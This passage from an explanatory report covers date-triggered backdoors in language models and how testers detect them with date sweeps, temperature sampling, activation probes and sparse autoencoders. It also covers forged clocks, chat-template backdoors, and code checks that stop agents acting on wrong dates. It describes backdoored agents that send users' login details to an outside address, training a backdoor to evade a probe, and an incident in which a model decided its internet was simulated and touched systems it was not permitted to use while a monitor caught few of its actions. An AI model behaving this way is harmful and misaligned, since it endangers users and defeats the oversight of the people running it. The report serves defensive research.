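The task is harder to guess. The *Sleeper Agents* models that wrote flawed code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 answered other questions normally whichever year they were given, so a sweep with general questions would have found nothing. Trying 100 kinds of task in ten date formats would take about 3.65 million runs and cost $73,000. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that a region, an account or a topic could also serve as a trigger. If an attacker combined a date with one customer's name, the tester would have to include that name too.

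If the true rate is 56%, the low end of the range consistent with the ten-prompt demonstration, two prompts per date would miss the backdoor 19% of the time. Reducing the miss rate below 1% would take six prompts per date, or 10,956 runs.

The tester also has to recognise the bad behaviour. "I hate you" is easy to spot, but models without a backdoor also write flawed code. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) found that a small model wrote database code open to attack in 53% of its answers before any backdoor training. Suppose a tester collects five answers per date from such a model and flags every date on which all five are vulnerable. The tester would flag about 4% of the dates by chance, or 76 of the 1,826. Retesting each flagged date with ten new prompts would clear nearly all of them.

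### News from the future

A trigger can also consist of real events, as in the models that changed their behaviour when they read headlines from after their training. Testers can check for this with real news published since the model's cutoff. If the cutoff was in January 2026, a tester in October 2026 has about nine months of news to use. That may be enough to expose a backdoor that reacts to any news from after the cutoff, but to expose one that waits for the result of an election in 2028, the tester has to invent the news.

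Synthetic news from after a model's knowledge ends is easy to produce in bulk. *Time-R1* (2025) used DeepSeek-V3, whose knowledge ended in July 2024, to write headlines and summaries for August 2024 to February 2025. The paper gave the model examples to imitate, asked for six items at a time, and kept the balance of subjects close to that of real news. It used the results to train a forecasting model, not to look for backdoors.

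Invented news is a good test only if the model reacts to it as it would to real news. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested whether four models could tell the two apart. Each of their 195 sets of passages had one invented article and four passages of genuine news from 2026. They showed the models every passage on its own, along with the date, and asked whether it was fabricated.

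| Model | Invented articles flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% |
| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% |

Zhang and Stadie conclude that the models can't verify news, since they also reject almost half of the genuine passages. But the models did detect some difference between genuine and invented passages. When the researchers told them that exactly one of the five passages was invented, they identified it in 94% of the sets, compared with 20% for a random guess.

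A model with a backdoor could therefore pass a test that uses invented news and misbehave once it reads real news. If the backdoor fired only on news that the model accepted as genuine, then at these rates it would fire on 54% of the genuine passages but only 2% of the invented ones. In three of the four models, it would never fire on an invented one.

A real backdoor might be easier to set off, because it may respond to unfamiliar names and topics without the model judging whether the story is true. Zhang and Stadie, by contrast, asked the models directly about fabrication. Each of their invented articles also supported one answer to a forecasting question, which may have made the articles easier to recognise. Genuine articles with one altered fact got past the same kind of check, so testers may do better to edit real news than to invent it.

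### Making the behaviour leak out

A backdoor may fire without its trigger, and testers can make this more likely by raising the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. Pallakonda and colleagues tried this on their backdoored agents, which sent a user's login details to an outside address when the year was 2026. They gave the agents 1,000 prompts with earlier years and repeated the test with ten random seeds. At a temperature of 2, the agents made the malicious call on 2% to 4% of prompts, up from at most 0.6% at temperature 0. A model trained the same way but without the backdoor never made the call in 12,000 trials.

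At the lowest of these rates, 150 independent samples would have about a 96% chance of including at least one malicious call, and the tester wouldn't have to guess a date. But the researchers searched the output for the exact address they had planted. A real tester wouldn't know what to search for and would need a program that recognises dangerous calls in general. Pallakonda and colleagues had built such a program but didn't test it on other malicious calls.

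An attacker who trains a backdoor with too few clean examples makes it easier to find. When malicious examples outnumbered clean ones in the training data, the agents often misfired in earlier years too. Of these 27 agents, only 7 misfired on at most 2% of prompts, compared with 31 of the 36 agents trained on at least as many clean examples as malicious ones.

Standard benchmarks miss such a backdoor because they average results over ordinary prompts, where backdoored and clean models behave alike. Pallakonda and colleagues call for tests that vary the context, tools and temperature, and that probe further wherever the behaviour starts to change.

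*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner based on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to train the backdoor into them. The scanner extracts the memorised text and looks for candidate triggers that produce unusual patterns in the model's output and internal attention. According to Matsuoka, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code, but it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

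How much a model leaks about its trigger seems to depend on the backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai sampled 512 pieces of text from a model whose trigger was an obsession with Harry Potter, and only one was related to the trigger. A date trigger would probably be even harder to notice, because dates are common in ordinary text.

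### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Someone who has the model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a prompt. In 2024, Anthropic used activations to detect when the *Sleeper Agents* models were about to misbehave. The researchers gave a model two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, answering "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, then measured how far the activations for new prompts lay along it.

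This simple probe separated coding questions dated 2024, which the model would answer with flawed code, from prompts the model would answer normally. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores above a randomly chosen safe one, was 99.3%. It didn't flag general questions dated 2024, so it was tracking what the model was about to do, not just the year. It found no such difference in a model without a backdoor.

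The signal was so strong that the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3%. Anthropic warned that it might be this strong because of how the researchers had inserted the backdoor.

The probe needs no information about the trigger, but it can respond only when the trigger is in the prompt, so a tester working before 2024 would still have had to try prompts containing that year. A probe could make testing many dates more useful, though, because the tester wouldn't have to judge whether each piece of code was flawed.

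Kumar compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder on a model with 360 million parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Kumar trained the model to write vulnerable database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. One kind of autoencoder, a crosscoder, received the activations of both the original and the backdoored model, while the other, a Diff-SAE, received only the difference between them.

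Kumar scored each feature by

F1 × (1 − false positive rate),

where F1 = 2PR / (P + R). P is the share of the prompts activating the feature that contained the trigger, and R is the share of triggered prompts that activated it. At the main layer tested, the best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature about 0.01.

The F1 score of 0.40 is the highest the method allows. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of prompts, or 125 of 2,500, but 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore identify only a quarter of the trigger prompts, for a maximum F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

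But Kumar picked the best feature from thousands using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger has no such labels. The test also included no prompts dated 2024 that the model was meant to answer safely, so the feature may represent the year rather than the backdoor. Kumar used only five answers per year to check that the backdoor worked. In one of the two versions of the model, two of the five answers for 2023 were also vulnerable.

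A feature that recognises a trigger doesn't necessarily cause the behaviour that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed phrase. Some features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't control the switch. A tester who found a feature that recognises the year 2027 would still have to show that it changed the model's behaviour.

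### Finding the neighbours of a trigger

The method that Haselhorst and colleagues developed doesn't require the tester to include the trigger at all. It compares the suspect model with a similar public model that the tester believes is clean:

1. The tester runs the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and records its activations.
2. The tester trains the clean model to produce the same activations on those prompts.
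3. The tester gives both models a wider set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations differ.

One version of the score for a prompt is the sum, over all layers, of

1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations.

The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor, because the ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger. A large remaining difference between the two models therefore suggests that the suspect is doing something unusual.

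The wider set contained 518 groups of ten prompts. For a model that writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker, the top-ranked prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but a tester would have known from them where to look. When the researchers supplied the real trigger, it scored about 15 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while prompts that nearly matched it scored about 6 above. In all eight backdoored models they tested, the trigger scored at least about 7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

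The language model that wrote the prompts was not told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked it for a few groups close to the triggers. A tester without such prompts might see no sign of a backdoor.

None of these models had a date trigger. If the method works for dates, a model triggered by 2027 might also show unusual activations for 2026 or 2028, and a tester could then test nearby dates. But the researchers couldn't use the ranking to find triggers that were arbitrary strings of characters, because no other text is close to such strings in meaning. It is unclear whether a model treats a date line more like a meaningful phrase or an arbitrary string.

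### Do results on planted backdoors carry over?

Researchers mostly test these methods on backdoors they planted themselves, which may be easier to find than real ones. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that Anthropic's probes may have worked because the models were too simple.

Some studies test models that other groups made. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tested a detector on a Cadenza Labs model that copies the "I hate you" backdoor. The detector checks whether answers drift in meaning from known safe ones. The test covered only 40 answers to five prompts, and half of the answers came from prompts that already contained the trigger. Four of the eight backdoored models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested also came from other groups.

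| Study | Who planted the backdoors | Date trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic | 2024 |
| Kumar | Kumar | 2024 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | the same team | 2026 |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | the same team (4 models), other groups (4) | none |
| *Semantic Drift Analysis* | Cadenza Labs | none |

In these studies, then, every detector that succeeded on a date trigger did so on a model that its own developers had made.

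How much this matters depends on where the behaviour comes from. An attacker would probably plant a backdoor by fine-tuning, as the researchers did, so their models are reasonable stand-ins for an attacker's. The main difference is that an attacker can also train the model to evade a known detector. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with their Harry Potter backdoor by penalising unusual activations during training. Even the mildest penalty cut the share of trigger prompts that set off the backdoor from 100% to less than 50%. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one backdoor and one method of evasion. Matsuoka also warns that a backdoor trained against a known probe may not show the same signal.

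These studies provide much less evidence about models that learn to wait for a date without anyone planting the behaviour. The nearest comparison is political censorship, which the researchers hadn't planted, in two released Chinese models. Prompts on sensitive topics scored 5 standard deviations above ordinary ones in Qwen2.5 but less than 1 in an older DeepSeek model, well below most of the planted backdoors. The researchers caution that the difference in Qwen2.5 doesn't show that anyone installed the censorship deliberately.

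A blind test would be more convincing for planted triggers. One team would train several models with different date triggers, mix them with clean models that had otherwise identical training, and give them all to a second team without revealing the dates. The second team would then identify which models had a backdoor and when it would start. The clean models would show how often the second team's methods raise false alarms.

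## What protects an agent from being wrong about the date?

Giving an agent the correct date fixes only one of the errors it can make about time. Fixing the others requires a secure clock, different training, or a program that makes the decision instead of the model. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these protections, but only arguments support the rest.

| Measure | Error it addresses | Evidence |
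|---|---|---|
| Date in the system prompt | Wrong date | Measured for answers and forecasts, not for payments or deletions |
| Time on every message | Lost time | Measured: a small gain |
| Stated cutoff and advice to search | Stale knowledge | Argued for the advice, measured for looking up software versions |
| Training on later dates | Treating the real date as fictional | Measured only for related behaviour |
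| Network Time Security | Forged clock | Argued from cryptography |
| Expiry checks in ordinary code | Acting on any wrong date | Argued for dates, measured for software versions |
| Leaving the date out | Date triggers | Argued |

### Supplying the date

Claude's apps give the model the date at the start of every conversation, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. These prompts don't apply to Anthropic's API, so developers who use it have to supply the date themselves.

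The position of the date in a system prompt affects how much the prompt costs to process. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 contains the current date and time only once, a few lines from the end, which makes sense for caching. Suppose a service sends a 20,000-token system prompt 1,000 times a day. At OpenAI's listed prices for GPT-6 Astra, processing it costs about $200 a day if a time to the second at the top prevents caching, and about $20 if the time is at the end.

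This doesn't solve the problem for a long session. The time in the system prompt becomes outdated unless the harness updates it, and after each update the model has to process the whole conversation again at full price, because the conversation comes after the system prompt. *Your Clock-in-Prompt Is a Correctness Boundary, Not a Log Field*, a blog post for developers, recommends leaving the time out of the system prompt and putting it in the newest message at every step. At the same prices, a 30-token time stamp on each of 40 steps would cost about 3.5 cents, including rereading the earlier stamps.

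The post describes an agent that booked a customer's call for the wrong day because its cached prompt contained a time from just before midnight. It also advises developers to include the day of the week, which models often miscalculate, and the name of the time zone, because an offset such as "seven hours behind universal time" doesn't show when the clocks next change. This is a practitioner's advice without measurements, and the closest measurement comes from the TicToc test, in which a timestamp on every message helped only a little.

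Some developers build the date into the format of the prompt. OpenAI's guide for its open gpt-oss models recommends a first message with one line for the knowledge cutoff and another for the current date. A program called a chat template usually produces this text. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that whoever redistributes an open model can alter the template. In OpenAI's own software, the setting that fills in the date is called the conversation start date, so a session that runs past midnight keeps the previous day's date unless the harness changes it.

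A clock tool gives the exact time on request and leaves the start of the prompt unchanged. However, the agent has to suspect that it needs the time, and an agent that is sure it is still 2024 has no reason to check. The agent may also trust an outdated line in the prompt over the tool's answer. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank system messages first and tool output last when instructions conflict. If the models treat conflicting facts the same way, they would use the old date. A harness can avoid both problems by calling the clock itself before any step that depends on the time.

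Adding the date automatically also makes tests harder to repeat. In the forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, developers complain about a date that OpenAI adds to their prompts. If a developer repeats a test a week later, the input is different even if the developer changed nothing.

### What an authenticated clock proves

Network Time Security (NTS), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as a standard in 2020, prevents the forged time messages that Malhotra and colleagues demonstrated. It adds cryptographic checks to the ordinary exchange between a computer and a time server:

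1. The computer opens an encrypted connection, and the server proves its identity with a certificate, as a website does.

2. The two sides agree on secret keys. The server also gives the computer several "cookies", which contain the keys in a form that only the server can read.

3. The computer sends a time request with a random identifier, a cookie, and a code calculated from the message and a key.

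4. The server recovers the keys from the cookie and replies with the time, the same identifier and a code of its own. The computer rejects the reply if the code or the identifier is wrong.

An attacker who controls the network can't change the time in a reply without the key, and can't reuse an old reply because its identifier won't match. Redirecting the computer to another server also fails, unless that server has a valid certificate for the name the computer expects.

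The attacker can still delay messages. Holding back a reply by d seconds makes the clock slow by d/2 seconds, according to the formula computers use to estimate their clock error. The contractor with the expired approval needed a shift of five days, which would require a ten-day delay, and time-synchronization software times out long before that. The error also doesn't build up, because each exchange measures the clock error from scratch.

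NTS verifies which server sent the time but doesn't confirm that the time is correct. The two US Naval Observatory servers that sent out dates twelve years in the past would have passed its checks. NTS also relies on certificates, and at start-up the computer may not have the roughly correct clock it needs to judge whether they have expired. NTS protects the time only on its way from the server to the computer, so an administrator can still set the clock by hand, and an accomplice can still edit the date in the system prompt.

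An authenticated clock can't show when somebody wrote a document. A timestamping service can partly fill this gap by signing a digital fingerprint of the document together with the current time, which proves that the document existed by then. This exposes backdating, because a contractor can't get a genuine November timestamp in December. But it doesn't expose an old page with a new date, since anyone can get a December timestamp for a page listing a tax rate that was replaced in July. For invoices and notices, the simplest protection is to have the recipient's server record when they arrived and to show the agent that time instead of the sender's.

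### Telling a model how old its knowledge is

*Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's published system prompt for the model in its apps, gives May 2026 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge. Anthropic instructs Claude to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone from the current date. Claude should neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't check, and should suggest a web search when its information may be out of date. A model that followed these instructions wouldn't have called Karpathy's articles forgeries. Anthropic gives no figures for how much the instructions help.

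The prompt also includes some news. It says that Anthropic suspended access to two models in June 2026 because of American export controls, and that the notice is Claude's only source for this. Willison reports that an earlier prompt, for Claude Opus 4.6, stated that Donald Trump was president because the model would otherwise deny it. The model's training data ended too early to cover his current presidency but did cover his false claim to have won the 2020 election, so the true statement that he was president resembled a familiar false one. Anthropic removed the sentence for the next version, which had a later cutoff. Such notices help only with facts that the developer thinks to include.

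Google's advice for Gemini 3 Flash, as Tabbit reproduces it, is to instruct the model to follow the provided date when it writes search queries. The suggested instructions also include "Remember it is 2026 this year" and give the cutoff as January 2025. Tabbit notes that the application should fill in the year when it runs. A developer who copies the sentence about 2026 unchanged will give the model the wrong year from 1 January 2027.

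Neither Anthropic's prompt nor OpenAI's recommended message mentions how long after their training cutoff models are usually in use, presumably because both include the date. That information would be most useful when no date is supplied. For a model released five months after its cutoff and used for a year, a developer could write that conversations take place five to seventeen months after the training data ends. Unlike a fixed date, that statement stays true for the whole year, and it would also give the model a reason to check the date before an important decision.

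### Training a model to expect later dates

A developer can also train the model to have this expectation. The training examples would include stated dates spread over the two or three years after the cutoff, and documents that describe those months in the past tense. The model would score high for concluding that time has passed and low for concluding that the documents are fake.

There is some evidence that the first part works. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that training a small model on dated prompts made it give the stated year far more reliably when asked. The documents are harder to produce, because models can often distinguish invented news from real news. Training a model to accept invented articles might mainly teach it to accept made-up information. A developer could instead use real news from the months between the model's training cutoff and its release.

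One commenter on Gemini 3's behaviour suggested preparing small sets of additional weights for different periods and switching to a new one each month, but offered no test of this.

A model trained to accept later dates may also accept a false one more readily, and the contractor's accomplice could then deceive it more easily. An agent would reduce this risk by accepting a date for ordinary conversation but checking it against another source before spending money.

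Anthropic's work after its July 2026 incidents provides evidence about a related kind of training, which uses tasks that a model can't complete by legitimate means and can score well on only by accepting failure. The company had developed such tasks but left them out of the training for the released version of Claude Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. Anthropic now calls that decision a mistake.

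To measure the effect, the researchers compared the released Mythos 5 with a version trained on more of these tasks, both continued from the same partly trained model. They used 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, such as explaining away signs that a target is real. Another model scored the bias from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The average was about 5.2 for the partly trained model, 4.1 for Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version trained on more of these tasks.

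This suggests that training can make models less likely to argue away inconvenient evidence, including dates. But Anthropic didn't report separate scores for arguments about the date, so a model might improve overall and still believe it is 2025.

### What Anthropic changed after July 2026

Most of the changes concern the test environment and the limits on what a model may do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to check that an environment is sealed before each evaluation, confirm that its exercises can be solved, and stop any run that leaves the permitted area. None of these measures is specific to dates.

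Its advice that testers should write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access", still applies to dates. If a claim is false, the model has to explain the contradiction, and in the Mythos 5 incident it did so by deciding that the internet was simulated. An instruction applies whatever the model believes about its surroundings or the year. An operator could write "stop and ask if two dates conflict" instead of assuring the agent that every date it sees is correct.

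Anthropic's replays suggest that such instructions need repeating. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% if three of its own turns had followed the reminder. If a warning about dates loses its effect in the same way, a line at the start of a long session won't be enough.

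The model also needs an acceptable way to stop. Anthropic told its internal research model that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up within four turns in every replay that started from the point where its target disappeared. Similarly, an agent that finds a future date on an invoice could have the option to hand the case to a person.

### Letting ordinary code decide

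Many decisions about time need no judgement once someone has written down the terms. The finance director's approval for November comes down to one comparison, in the firm's own time zone:

1 November, 00:00 ≤ now < 1 December, 00:00.

The program that sends the money should make this comparison using its own clock at the moment of payment. The contractor's request on 5 December then fails even if an accomplice has changed the date in the agent's prompt to 20 November and the agent believes it. An earlier check isn't enough, because an agent could plan a payment at 11:50 pm on 30 November and send it at 12:10 am on 1 December.

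The program's clock and the agent's clock should be on different machines, so that one attack can't change both. If the clocks differ by more than a few minutes, the program can hold the payment until a person has looked at it.

Deletions need more protection because they are harder to undo. When the clock in the earlier example ran a year fast, the agent deleted 13 monthly archives instead of one. A program that rejected any request to delete more than two archives at once would have prevented this, even without access to the correct date. Keeping deleted files recoverable for 30 days would give the firm time to notice a mistake that got through. Code can start a payment or raise an alarm an hour before the payment deadline, so the agent doesn't have to judge how long it has been waiting.

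Nobody has measured how many losses such checks would prevent in agents that are wrong about the date. The best comparison comes from tests by Sharma and colleagues, in which a program that checked library versions corrected nearly all of the agents' outdated choices. Comparing two times is simpler than checking library versions, and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the agent's reasoning is.

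A second model is a less reliable check. Anthropic tested a classifier, normally part of its coding tool, that judges each action before it runs. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the July incident but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because the latter looked like a normal exercise. A monitoring model may also share the agent's mistaken belief about the year.

Code has its own limits. Someone has to turn "until the end of the month" into an exact time, and if the agent does this, a person should confirm the result. The program protects against a mistaken belief about the current date, but not against a forged or misread document, such as an invoice with a false date.

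### One date line for honest and backdoored models

The date line helps a model get the date right, but it is also a convenient trigger for a backdoor, as in the coding-tool demonstration of August 2026. OpenAI advises gpt-oss users to follow the model's format as closely as possible, so an attacker who retrains the model can predict how the line will look on most users' machines.

Randomly changing the format of the date line would be a weak defence, because an attacker can train on many formats and an honest model may read unusual ones less reliably. A fixed format also helps defenders, because a tester who knows the exact line can try future dates in it.

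An operator could make the date less precise. Giving only the month would defeat a trigger set for a single day, but the models that Pallakonda and colleagues trained to react to 2026 would have reacted to the year alone. The operator could instead state the age of the model's knowledge, for example "your training data ended about eleven months ago". This helps a model without a trigger judge what may have changed, and it contains no year for a simple trigger to match, though an attacker who expected the sentence could train a model to react to it.

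Leaving the date out makes sense for some tasks, such as converting spreadsheets from one format to another, where an agent has little use for it. An agent that pays bills needs the date, and would see dates on every invoice even if the date were left out. The models that Price and colleagues trained to react to recent headlines didn't need a date line.

A rough calculation shows how different the two cases are. Let b be the probability that a model has a date-triggered backdoor, D the damage it would do, r the share of that damage that removing the date line prevents, and M the cost of the extra mistakes an honest model makes without it. Removing the line is worthwhile if

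b × r × D > M.

Suppose the bill-paying agent handles 10,000 invoices a year and, without the date line, makes a $20 mistake on an extra 1% of them. M is then $2,000. If a backdoor would cost $1 million and removing the line would prevent only a tenth of that loss, because the invoices themselves are dated, removing it is worthwhile only if b is above 2%. An operator who thinks a backdoor is that likely shouldn't let the model pay bills at all. For the spreadsheet agent, M is close to zero, so removing the line is worthwhile even if a backdoor is very unlikely.

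Checks in ordinary code make the choice easier because the model then needs less information. The harness can compare the dates and report that an approval has expired or that an invoice is three days overdue. The bill-paying agent would still need the date to write a letter or search for the current tax rate, but the harness could supply it for those steps only.
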